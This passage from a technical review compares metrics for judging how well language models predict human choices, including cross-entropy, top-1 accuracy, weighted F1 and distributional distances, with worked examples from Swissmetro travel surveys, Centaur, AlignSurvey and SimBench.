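| Familiar decision task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options with uncertain rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The last result is a large improvement on Llama, but Centaur's probabilities may still not be good forecasts. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If these questions also had five, giving each answer a probability of one fifth would have scored ln 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

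### Why Centaur's loss is low

Critics have mostly accepted these scores but disputed how to interpret them. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use these habits to predict choices without using any information about the task. If someone repeats their previous choice 90% of the time, a model that always assigns that option a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.325, even if it uses no information about the options.

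Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat the specialized cognitive models without a description of the task, but that on other tasks it did worse than those models when the choice history was missing.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with a false instruction always to answer "J", or deleted everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions and on two in the third. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand instructions. However, its loss was significantly lower with the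 full text in every comparison. When only the instructions were removed, the text still showed what people saw and what happened after each choice, and a model might infer the task from that.

A broader test supports the view that such models use more than the history of choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained, where k is the number of options and ln k the loss from giving each the same probability:

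R = (ln k − loss with information removed) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt)

R averaged 0.84 across the eight models in this analysis without the instructions. It fell to −0.12 when the researchers also replaced details of the stimuli and feedback with vague phrases such as "some points", and to −0.26 when almost nothing but the choice history remained. The stimulus and feedback details accounted for 75.7% of the total loss of information.

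These negative values show that the models became worse than a uniform guess. A model with no useful information could still reach R = 0 by spreading its probability evenly, but these models put too much probability on wrong choices. They had never been trained on prompts altered in this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models use the stimuli, but weaker evidence that the choice history contains little that could help predict the next choice. It also tested smaller relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself.

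Oh and Gobet suggest using these models to estimate how predictable people are, which would supply the unknown entropy. On 38 Psych-101 tasks, eight models of very different sizes had average losses between 0.509 and 0.537, and seemed to be approaching a common limit. A version of Centaur that the researchers trained had a loss of 0.524. On 18 new experiments, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, with no sign of a limit, so the estimate is plausible only for familiar kinds of experiment. Even there, the apparent limit may reflect the training method rather than how predictable people are.

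### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

A model with a low loss may still behave unrealistically when it generates a whole series of choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a task with two options, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds reversing after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices generated by a standard learning model better than Llama did. But when each model had to continue from its own earlier choices, Centaur adapted less clearly to the reversal. In some runs, it kept choosing the option that was now rewarded only 20% of the time.

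In a second task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as the specialized model did, but its own choices did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for the same task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. The two studies measured different features of the simulated behaviour, so the average reward can be realistic even if the response to the number of remaining rounds is not.

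Cross-entropy is comparable between models only if they were given the same information before each choice. In the Swissmetro survey, a model given a respondent's first eight choices would probably predict the ninth with a low loss, but that would be little evidence of how well it would predict choices from only a person's age, income and trip. This matters for travel forecasts because a planner predicting the use of a new railway does not have each passenger's previous choices on that railway.

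*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that successful prediction does not explain how people think. It also argues that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough, and that the model behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. The first point matters to psychologists, but planners can use accurate probabilities without a theory of what produced them. Implausible behaviour under unusual conditions concerns planners more, because their forecasts are often about conditions that have not yet occurred.

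Binz and many of the same colleagues have since assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*). On tasks outside its training data, Centaur again had a lower loss than its base model, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Its advantage therefore carries over to new experiments. But habits such as repeating a choice could carry over too, so the improvement doesn't show which information Centaur uses or settle the dispute over shortcuts.

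The same study used individual cross-entropy to compare ordinary models before and after they were trained to be assistants. Loss was higher than in the base models by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The models' top-1 accuracy also fell, so excessive confidence was not the only cause.

The lowest average loss among the ordinary models was 1.557, for Qwen2.5-72B. This is more than three times Centaur's loss of 0.44 on Psych-101, but the two losses cannot be used to measure how much better Centaur is, because they come from different experiments, which vary in unpredictability and in the number of possible answers.

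## Top-1 accuracy and weighted F1

Neither Swissmetro study recorded the probabilities needed to compute individual cross-entropy, but the model's answers could still be scored as right or wrong. The simplest measure is top-1 accuracy, the fraction of travellers for whom the model's answer matches the actual choice. Both studies mainly report F1 scores, which measure the errors for each option separately and then average the results.

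### From a confusion table to F1

A confusion table counts every combination of actual and predicted choice. Suppose a model predicts the choices of 100 travellers:

| Actual choice | Predicted train | Predicted Swissmetro | Predicted car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Swissmetro | 1 | 40 | 9 | 50 |
| Car | 1 | 14 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 4 | 60 | 36 | 100 |

The correct predictions are on the diagonal. There are 2 + 40 + 25 = 67 of them, so top-1 accuracy is 0.67.

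*Precision* is the fraction of the model's predictions of an option that are correct. The model predicted the train four times and was right twice, so its precision for the train is 0.50. *Recall* is the fraction of actual choices of an option that the model predicted correctly. Ten people took the train and the model predicted this for two of them, so its recall for the train is 0.20.

The F1 score of an option is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall:

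F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct / (actual + predicted)

For the train, F1 is 2 × 2 / (10 + 4) = 0.286. The ordinary mean of 0.50 and 0.20 is 0.35, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower value. A model therefore needs both good precision and good recall for a high F1. If it never predicts an option that people chose, the F1 for that option is zero.

| Option | Precision | Recall | F1 |
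|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.286 |
| Swissmetro | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| Car | 0.694 | 0.625 | 0.658 |

*Macro F1* is the plain average of the three F1 scores, 0.557. *Weighted F1* multiplies each score by the fraction of people who really chose that option:

weighted F1 = 0.10 × 0.286 + 0.50 × 0.727 + 0.40 × 0.658 = 0.655

Rare options affect macro F1 much more than they affect accuracy or weighted F1. If the model had predicted the train for two of the six train passengers it assigned to the Swissmetro, accuracy would have risen by 0.02 and weighted F1 by 0.03, but macro F1 would have risen by 0.08.

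### Actual or predicted counts as weights

Alsaleh and Farooq weight each option by how often people chose it, which is the usual definition. Liu and colleagues describe the weight as the number of test records "predicted to choose" the option. Under this description, the weights in the example would be 0.04, 0.60 and 0.36, and weighted F1 would be 0.685 instead of 0.655.

If weighted F1 uses predicted counts as weights, a model could ignore the travellers and still score well. A model that always answered "Swissmetro" would give that option all the weight and score 0.695 on the Swissmetro test set, higher than any method Liu and colleagues tested.

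The wording is probably a slip, because they then say the weights reflect each option's prevalence. Their results also fit the usual definition. The published shares for their best persona method correspond to 16 answers for the train, 207 for the Swissmetro and 177 for the car. If 5, 152 and 118 of these were correct, macro F1 would be 0.556 and weighted F1 0.683, as reported. If the weights were predicted counts, no confusion table for these 400 answers would give both scores. A few other tables also give both scores under the usual definition, but all have 275 correct answers, so the method's top-1 accuracy was about 0.69.

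### Always answering "Swissmetro"

In the test set of Liu and colleagues, 213 of the 400 choices were for the Swissmetro. A model that always gave that answer would have an accuracy of 213/400, or 0.533. Its recall for the Swissmetro would be 1 and its precision 0.533:

F1 for the Swissmetro = 2 × 213 / (213 + 400) = 0.695

The F1 scores for the train and the car would both be zero. Weighted F1 would therefore be 0.5325 × 0.695 = 0.370, and macro F1 would be 0.695 / 3 = 0.232.

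A program that drew each answer at random, using the observed shares as probabilities, would have a lower accuracy than this majority rule but a higher weighted F1, though neither uses any information about the travellers. On average, the program's precision and recall for each option would both equal that option's share, so its F1 for the option would be about the same as the share. Its accuracy and weighted F1 would both be about 0.06² + 0.533² + 0.407² = 0.45.

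The majority rule's accuracy increases as the shares become less even. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset in which 95% of choices are for one option. A model that always predicts that option is 95% accurate, so accuracy is hard to interpret without the observed shares.

### Reported scores on Swissmetro

Liu and colleagues tested all their methods on the same 400 choices. The score for LiTransMC, the model that Alsaleh and Farooq fine-tuned, comes from a different set of 200 choices.

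| Method | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Swissmetro" (calculated above) | 0.232 | 0.370 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.407 | 0.543 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.429 | 0.594 |
| Multinomial logit | 0.474 | 0.606 |
| Persona from same group | 0.542 | 0.657 |
| Persona from fitted function | 0.556 | 0.683 |
| LiTransMC | – | 0.6845 |

In their text, Liu and colleagues give the multinomial logit model a macro F1 of 0.393 and a weighted F1 of 0.527, both lower than in the table. These must be errors, because the improvements they report over that model, 17.3% and 12.7%, match only the scores in the table.

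GPT-4o without personas did worse than the logit model on both top-1 accuracy and weighted F1, even with examples in the prompt. Personas improved its scores, and most of the gain came from having any persona at all. Drawing one at random from the traveller's own demographic group raised weighted F1 from 0.594 to 0.657, and the fitted function added another 0.026.

Alsaleh and Farooq describe LiTransMC as on par with the best persona method and even marginally better. Their weighted F1 scores differ by 0.0015, but one more correct answer in 200 would typically change weighted F1 by about 0.005, so the difference is too small to show which is better. The gain from fine-tuning is clearer, since the same model, Gemma 3 12B, had a weighted F1 of at most 0.6246 before it.

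They also quote weighted F1 scores from an earlier Swissmetro study by Mo and colleagues: 0.648 for GPT-3.5, 0.676 for a neural network and 0.639 for a multinomial logit model. That logit model scored 0.033 higher than the one Liu and colleagues fitted. Differences in the test choices, the model's variables or both may explain this gap, which is more than 20 times the gap between LiTransMC and the persona method.

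Scores from different surveys are even harder to compare. Among untuned models, the best average weighted F1 was 0.619 on Swissmetro, 0.661 on the London trips and 0.462 on the Brightwater survey. Brightwater respondents chose among more modes and had similar profiles, which made their choices harder to tell apart.

### A pick at 51% and a pick at 99%

None of these scores depends on how confident a model was. If the 45-year-old traveller drives, a model that gave the Swissmetro 55% and the car 35% has made one error, and so has a model that gave them 98% and 1%. Both errors affect accuracy and F1 equally, although their log losses are 1.05 and 4.61.

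Researchers who build choice models have long objected to top-1 accuracy, which they call the hit rate or "percent correctly predicted". Muñoz and colleagues cite a version of the argument from the economist Kenneth Train, who wrote the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*. If one person has a 99% chance of choosing an option and another has a 51% chance, the hit rate treats the two predictions the same, as if everyone chose their most probable option. But a 51% probability means that almost half of such people are expected to choose something else. For the same reason, counting top-1 picks can distort the predicted share of people who choose each option.

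With three or more options, the hit rate also doesn't reflect how a model divides the remaining probability. Muñoz and colleagues compare two models that both give the right option 50%. The first gives the other two options 49% and 1%, and the second gives them 25% each. Only the first rates a wrong option almost as likely as the right one, but both get the same credit.

Accuracy also does not change smoothly with probability. Raising the probability of the right option from 51% to 99% has no effect on accuracy, but with two options, raising it from 49% to 51% turns an error into a correct answer. Muñoz and colleagues point out that this makes accuracy unsuitable for fitting a model, because fitting requires a score that changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

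They instead build a confusion table from probabilities, adding each traveller's predicted probabilities to the row for the option that person chose. A prediction of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35 adds those amounts to the three columns. Accuracy is then the average probability given to the chosen option. On new Swissmetro choices, a statistical model had an accuracy of 0.604 and a machine-learning model 0.605. But in the table, for people who took the train, the first model gave the train an average probability of 22% and the second 29%.

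This version distinguishes a probability of 51% from one of 99%. But it equals one minus the total variation distance between the forecast and the single recorded choice, so it also rewards overconfidence and is not a proper score. It is more useful for finding which options a model confuses than for choosing between models.

### The highest possible accuracy

When people in the same situation choose differently, no model can predict all of them. If 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35 are the true probabilities for the 45-year-old traveller, the best answer is "Swissmetro", and it will be wrong 45% of the time. For a whole population, the highest expected accuracy is the average of each person's largest true probability:

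highest expected accuracy = E[maxₖ P(Y = k | X)]

The limit on accuracy is 0.9 for the town and the villages, where nine in ten people make the locally usual choice. The correct predictor reaches this limit, and its weighted F1 is also 0.9. If every traveller in the Swissmetro test set had the same true probabilities, equal to the observed shares, the limit would be 0.533. The majority rule would reach it, and perfect probabilities would give no higher accuracy.

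The limit depends on what the description X contains. Adding a traveller's habits to X could raise it. The personas of Liu and colleagues may help GPT-4o use the description better, but they cannot raise the limit. The method selects them using only details already in X, so they add no information about the traveller.

Nobody knows the limit on predictive performance for the Swissmetro survey. Similar results from very different models can suggest a limit, as in a British survey on Covid vaccination that Muñoz and colleagues analysed. Respondents chose between two vaccines, each available free or for a fee, or no vaccine. Eight models, from a multinomial logit to a neural network, gave the chosen option an average probability of 0.33 or 0.34 on new choices. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit regardless of a model's complexity. On Swissmetro, the same kinds of model ranged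 from 0.59 to 0.64, so the weaker ones had not reached the limit for that survey.

A score against the majority's answer doesn't have this limit, because exact vote shares always identify the majority unless there is a tie. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, used such scores on ChaosNLI, the dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of texts. They asked a model with 7 billion parameters to state a distribution over the possible answers, then trained it in different ways:

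| Training | Weighted F1 | Jensen-Shannon distance from people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 0.547 | 0.375 |
| Favour the majority answer | 0.684 | 0.477 |
| Match the votes | 0.767 | 0.181 |

Training on the majority answer improved weighted F1 but moved the stated distributions further from people's votes. Training on the votes themselves, with more weight on texts that divided people, improved weighted F1 and moved the distributions closer to the votes. Someone looking only at weighted F1 would have judged both kinds of training successful.

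### When one decision is needed

Some applications need a single answer. Muñoz and colleagues mention passport gates, fraud detection and film suggestions, and a travel app that recommends one mode of transport is similar. If all wrong answers are equally bad, top-1 accuracy directly measures how often the system gets the decision right. Weighted F1 is harder to interpret, though the separate precision and recall figures can show which users the system serves badly.

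Accuracy also has the practical advantage of not requiring probabilities. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (2021) uses it because many classifiers do not produce probabilities, so their log-likelihood cannot be computed. Nor can it be computed for a language model when researchers have saved only the name of the mode it chose. When probabilities are available, a study can report both kinds of score. *A Multinomial Probit Model for Asymmetric Choice Responses* (2026) uses the hit rate for single predictions and the log score for the full distribution. The log score is individual cross-entropy with the sign reversed.

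If some errors are worse than others, the top-1 pick may be the wrong decision even when the probabilities are exact. Suppose a bank's model gives a payment a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The top-1 pick is "genuine", but if a check costs 1 franc and a missed fraud costs 1,000, the bank should check the payment. If the probability were 0.01%, the check would not be worthwhile. The bank therefore needs reliable probabilities, and top-1 accuracy does not measure whether they are reliable.

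## Why better top-1 accuracy can come with worse choice shares

Top-1 accuracy is highest when a model gives each person's likeliest option, but counting those answers can produce the wrong shares. Suppose 60% of travellers with a given description take the car, 30% take the train and 10% take the bus. A model that always answers "car" is right 60% of the time, the highest accuracy possible. But it predicts that nobody takes the train or the bus, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between its shares and the observed ones is 0.164 in natural logs. A model that draws each answer at random with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets the shares right on average, but only 46% of its answers are correct.

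### Picking and sampling

The conflict arises when people with the same description choose differently, and a study records one answer per person and uses those answers to calculate both accuracy and shares. Let pᵢ be the true probability of option i, and aᵢ the fraction of the model's answers that name it. If the description is all the model has to go on, its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ

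Changing one answer from "train" to "car" raises the expected number of correct answers by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so accuracy is highest when every answer is "car". But the fractions aᵢ are also the predicted shares, which match the observed shares only if aᵢ = pᵢ for every option. Accuracy is then 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, which is 14 percentage points lower than the 0.6 from always answering "car".

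A model that answers in proportion to people's choices can be less accurate than one that always gives the most common choice. The size of this loss depends on how people divide among the options. It is zero if everyone chooses the same option, because always giving that option also produces the right shares. It is also zero if people divide equally, because every answer is then equally likely to be correct.

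Lowering the temperature moves a model from sampling towards picking, because it concentrates the answers on the likeliest option. The table shows the expected results in a large sample for a model that starts from the true probabilities:

| Temperature | Predicted car / train / bus | Top-1 accuracy | Weighted F1 | JSD (natural logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.164 |
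| 0.25 | 94% / 6% / 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 78% / 20% / 2% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 47% / 33% / 19% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.012 |

Lowering the temperature from 2 to 1 improves both accuracy and choice shares, so a model whose answers are too evenly spread can improve on both scores if its answers become more concentrated. Lowering the temperature below 1 still raises accuracy but makes the shares worse.

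Unlike accuracy, weighted F1 peaks at an intermediate temperature and then falls, because an option that the model never predicts has an F1 of zero. Weighted F1, the main score in both Swissmetro studies, therefore conflicts less with the choice shares than accuracy does.

### When people have different top picks

Most samples contain people with many different descriptions, so errors in the counted picks can cancel. In the earlier example, where 90% of town residents take the train and 90% of villagers drive, picking the most likely option for each person gives 50% train and 50% car, which are exactly the true shares. Sampling from the true probabilities gives the same expected shares but lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.82.

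That result depends on the two places being the same size. If 70% of the people lived in the town, 66% of the sample would take the train, but the picks would predict 70%. Whatever the sizes, the picks also give the wrong shares within each place, since they predict that every town resident takes the train and every villager goes by car. Checking only the pooled shares can therefore miss the conflict.

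### Separating the pick from the shares

A study that keeps the model's probabilities can get both accurate shares and the best top-1 accuracy from the same forecast. For the travellers who divide 60/30/10, averaging the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) over the whole group gives the correct shares. Picking the most likely option from that vector, the car, gives an accuracy of 0.60, which is the highest possible.

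A traffic simulation cannot use averaged probabilities, because each simulated traveller has to take one mode. Drawing each traveller's mode at random from the probabilities, as Meister and colleagues suggest, keeps the expected traffic right. This lowers accuracy, but that matters little because the simulated travellers do not need to match particular people.

The conflict can also enter through training. Reinforcement learning, a common stage in turning a language model into an assistant, makes answers with a high reward more likely. It often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives option i a probability of p(i) and the option's average reward is r(i), the best distribution under this rule satisfies:

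π(i) ∝ p(i) · exp(r(i) / β)

Suppose the starting model has the true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches a person's recorded choice. The average rewards are also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, training moves the model's probabilities to 0.749, 0.205 and 0.046. With β = 0.1, it moves them to 0.975, 0.024 and 0.001. Accuracy improves in both cases, but the model's probabilities are no longer right, and averaging them can't restore the shares.

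*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) makes the same argument about models trained to reason correctly. If a model already matches human responses, rewarding correct answers more than wrong ones makes it match those responses less closely. In the paper's experiments, training on human behaviour made an instruction-tuned model more human-like, while training on people's preferences between answers could make it less so.

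Training on individual choices does not create this problem if the loss is cross-entropy, which is lowest at the true probabilities. Selecting a model by how well its top choices score can still create it. Alsaleh and Farooq chose LiTransMC by weighted F1 from at most five versions, one for each pass through the training data. This could have favoured a version whose answers were too concentrated, but with so few versions the effect was probably small.

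### The 396 travel configurations

Alsaleh and Farooq plotted weighted F1 against the errors in the predicted shares for all 396 combinations of model, dataset and prompt settings. Models whose answers concentrated on the most common mode tended to have higher F1 than models that spread their answers more evenly. But they also tended to predict the rarer modes too seldom, so their predicted shares were further from the observed ones and their JSD was higher.

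On the London trips, Stealth 1.2 7B had the most accurate choice shares by mean absolute error, but its F1 was slightly lower than that of the leading models. On Swissmetro, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, fitted the shares well although its weighted F1 without examples averaged only 0.395. Among the untuned results on Swissmetro, Gemma 3 12B had the highest weighted F1, while the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had the lowest JSD.

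But in many cases, F1 and the accuracy of the choice shares improved or worsened together. On Swissmetro, Gemma 3 12B and two small versions of DeepSeek R1 combined a high F1 with small errors in the shares. In some runs, Mistral 7B and Stealth 1.3 7B predicted the dominant mode too often and did worse on both measures. Adding examples from similar travellers to the prompt usually improved F1 and made the models predict rare modes more often. LiTransMC had a higher F1 than its untuned version and the lowest JSD in the study.

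These exceptions fit the argument, which compares ways of answering from the same information. A model that gets better at telling train passengers from drivers can improve both its top-1 accuracy and its choice shares. The two conflict when the model's information stays the same and only the concentration of its answers changes.

The effect of model size on the Brightwater survey results is a possible example. Without examples in the prompt, larger models tended to favour the common modes more strongly. Alsaleh and Farooq report that this could raise F1 slightly while JSD increased. With examples from similar travellers, larger models improved on both measures.

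The evidence on Gemma 3 12B is less clear. With random examples, it had the highest F1 on the London trips. Alsaleh and Farooq state in one passage that it also had the lowest mean absolute error and JSD, but in another that it often put too much weight on the leading mode, with larger errors in some cases. Differences between individual runs may explain the inconsistency, but these results are weak evidence for a general conflict between top-1 accuracy and accurate choice shares.

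The temperature results suggest that many of the models were already close to always giving one answer. In the example above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 0.46 to 0.53. Alsaleh and Farooq used the same two temperatures and split the explained variation in weighted F1 between model, type of examples, prompt style and temperature. Temperature accounted for only 0.10% on Swissmetro, 0.12% on Brightwater and 0.005% on the London trips.

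One explanation is that the models gave nearly all their probability to one option, so halving the temperature changed few answers. Another is that weighted F1 changes less with temperature than accuracy does. The recorded answers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### GPT-4o and Claude in AlignSurvey

Two widely used models show the same split on opinion surveys. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had models predict how individual respondents had answered questionnaires. It measured the accuracy of these predictions and used the Wasserstein distance to compare the distribution of predicted answers with the distribution of people's actual answers.

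They used a new survey of 1,679 people about topics such as public services and social mobility, the China Household Income Project (CHIP) and the US General Social Survey (GSS). The prompts contained either no examples or three. For distance, lower is better:

| Survey and prompt | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Distance, GPT-4o | Distance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
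| New survey, no examples | 46.6% | 42.1% | 2.13 | 1.78 |
| New survey, three examples | 47.9% | 43.0% | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| CHIP, no examples | 53.4% | 47.2% | 1.93 | 1.89 |
| CHIP, three examples | 54.3% | 48.0% | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| GSS, no examples | 32.8% | 33.9% | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| GSS, three examples | 33.9% | 34.6% | 1.03 | 1.11 |

In five of the six comparisons, the more accurate model had the worse distribution. On the new survey and on CHIP without examples, GPT-4o was more accurate, but Claude was closer in distribution. On the GSS, Claude was more accurate and GPT-4o was closer in distribution. The exception was CHIP with three examples, where GPT-4o was better on both measures.

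The distances are useful mainly for ranking models on the same survey. If neighbouring answers were one step apart and both scores covered the same responses, GPT-4o's 2.13 on the new survey would mean its wrong answers were off by at least four steps on average. That seems large for opinion questions, so the distances may be in some other unit.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned three small open models on interviews and survey data, including answers from the same three surveys, and named the results SurveyLM. On the new survey, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 16.4% to 55.5% and reduced its distance from 1.85 to 0.054. On the GSS, its accuracy rose from 25.3% to 51.5% and its distance fell from 1.24 to 0.18. As with LiTransMC, training on relevant data improved both scores. A model therefore does not have to give up one to gain the other, even though GPT-4o and Claude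 rank differently on the two.

### Scoring individuals and subgroups separately

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), a study of political surveys, comes closer to a direct test because it took both the pick and the shares from the same distributions. It compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open models, with 32 million simulated responses in total. Each prompt described one real respondent. The study used vote choice in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and seven questions from 2021 about social and cultural change in the United States.

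If a method gave a distribution for each person, Ahnert and colleagues used the most likely option in each distribution to calculate macro F1. To predict the shares in subgroups such as women or residents of one state, they averaged the full distributions. If a method gave a single answer, they assigned that answer a probability of 1.

The table compares two of the methods, one restricting the model to a single answer and the other asking it to state a percentage for each option. All values are differences from a common method that uses the probabilities of the first token. A higher F1 is better, and so is a lower subgroup distance:

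| Survey | F1, single answer | F1, stated percentages | Subgroup distance, single answer | Subgroup distance, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vote 2016 | +0.148 | +0.118 | +0.045 | −0.028 |
| German vote 2017 | +0.242 | +0.233 | −0.165 | −0.219 |
| German vote 2025 | +0.218 | +0.216 | −0.287 | −0.296 |
| US attitudes 2021 | +0.015 | +0.011 | +0.012 | −0.016 |

The distance is total variation for the three elections and Wasserstein for the attitude questions. On all four surveys, single answers had higher F1, while stated percentages had lower distance. The differences in F1 were small, under 0.01 on three surveys, so using the most likely option from a stated distribution made individual predictions only slightly worse. This supports keeping the whole distribution and choosing the single answer from it.

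The single-answer method did not always give worse shares. When the models generated reasoning before choosing one answer, the subgroup distance for the 2025 German election was slightly lower than when they gave percentages. Individual performance and subgroup fit also depend on how well a model interprets the question and the information about the person. Smaller models did worse than larger ones with most methods, regardless of the measure.

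Ahnert and colleagues also looked for the voters who were hardest to predict from their descriptions. These included a strong Democrat in California who reported voting for Trump and an extremely conservative strong Republican in Texas who reported voting for Clinton. A model that picks the most likely candidate will be wrong about both. If it gives the unlikely candidate a few percent probability for every voter with a similar description, its top choice will still be wrong for these two, but it can predict how many voters make the unlikely choice.

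### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of predicted distributions. It tests 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions cover political opinions, personality, moral dilemmas, risky choices, jokes and general knowledge, and the participants come from more than 130 countries.

In the benchmark, a model predicts the distribution of answers in a group rather than one person's answer. One part contains 7,167 questions about the general population of each dataset, such as American workers on an online task platform. The other contains 6,343 cases from five large surveys, and each case specifies one characteristic of the group, such as an age range or religion. Hu and colleagues chose the questions for this part because the groups differed most on them.

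They scored each prediction by comparing it with a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability. If P is the distribution of people's answers, Q the model's prediction, U the uniform distribution and TV the total variation distance, the basic score is:

S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means the forecast is no better than the uniform distribution. For the travellers who divide 60/30/10, the uniform distribution has a distance of 0.267. A forecast of 100% for the car has a distance of 0.40, so it scores −50, although its top-1 pick is the best possible.

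The basic formula fails when people split equally among the options, because the denominator is then zero. The benchmark therefore divides by the average of TV(P, U) over the dataset, so an error of a given size lowers the score by the same number of points on every question in that dataset.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 34.52. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, and ten of those had negative scores, which means their predictions were worse on average than giving every option the same probability. Claude's average total variation distance was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform distribution.

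Hu and colleagues write that the best model's predictions are still closer to uniform than to people's answers. The score does not show this because it does not directly compare the model's predictions with the uniform distribution. Two models can have the same score if one spreads probability too evenly and the other concentrates it on the wrong option.

The best models did well on survey questions about opinions and attitudes but worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. On jokes, conspiracy beliefs and a test of manipulative personality traits, they often did worse than the uniform distribution. Good results on opinion surveys are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how people will choose between trains and cars.

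More reasoning made little difference. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason reduced its score from 40.80 to 39.46, while raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini increased its score from 27.77 to 28.99. Specifying a characteristic of the group reduced the scores of all five models in that comparison, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. By characteristic, the drop was largest for how religious people were, at 9.9 points.

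### Consensus and disagreement

Several models in SimBench came in two versions, one from before instruction tuning (the base model) and one from after it. The table shows the scores for some of these pairs:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.90 | 18.32 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
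| OLMo-2-7B | 2.56 | −21.36 |

Instruction tuning helped the larger models in the table and hurt the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues then compared 13 pairs of models on questions with different levels of human disagreement. They measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

Instruction tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement increased (correlation −0.942), and the average effect became negative above a normalized entropy of about 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. The 60/30/10 split in the travel example is just above this threshold, at 0.82.

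The argument about picks predicts this pattern. Concentrating the probability on one option improves both the pick and the distribution when nearly everyone agrees, but it removes real minority choices from the distribution when people disagree. Hu and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards a single best response.

The correlation describes an average trend. The plot groups the questions by entropy and shows the mean change for each group, which hides most of the variation between individual questions. A regression on more than 200,000 individual results explained only 17% of the variation in total variation distance, even though it also accounted for the dataset and the model.

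Part of the base models' advantage on divided questions may come from near-uniform predictions rather than knowledge of people. The uniform distribution fits perfectly when people split evenly among the options and poorly when they agree, so any model close to it will show the same pattern. Overall, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored only 1.21, hardly better than the uniform distribution.

Hu and colleagues also obtained the two versions' distributions differently, using token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned ones. They found that stated percentages worked much better for the instruction-tuned models, so this choice did not put those models at a disadvantage. But the measured change combines the effects of training and method.

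Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate the benefits of instruction tuning from the harm of concentrating probability. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's prediction. They fit two regressions, one for that entropy and one for the score, and both include the human entropy, the dataset and the model family.

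Instruction tuning lowered the prediction's normalized entropy by an average of 0.11. A one-unit increase in that entropy was associated with a score 15.60 points higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points, allowing for rounding. The direct effect was +6.46 points, so the total effect was +4.72 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the direct effect comes from better instruction following and better reasoning about the described group.

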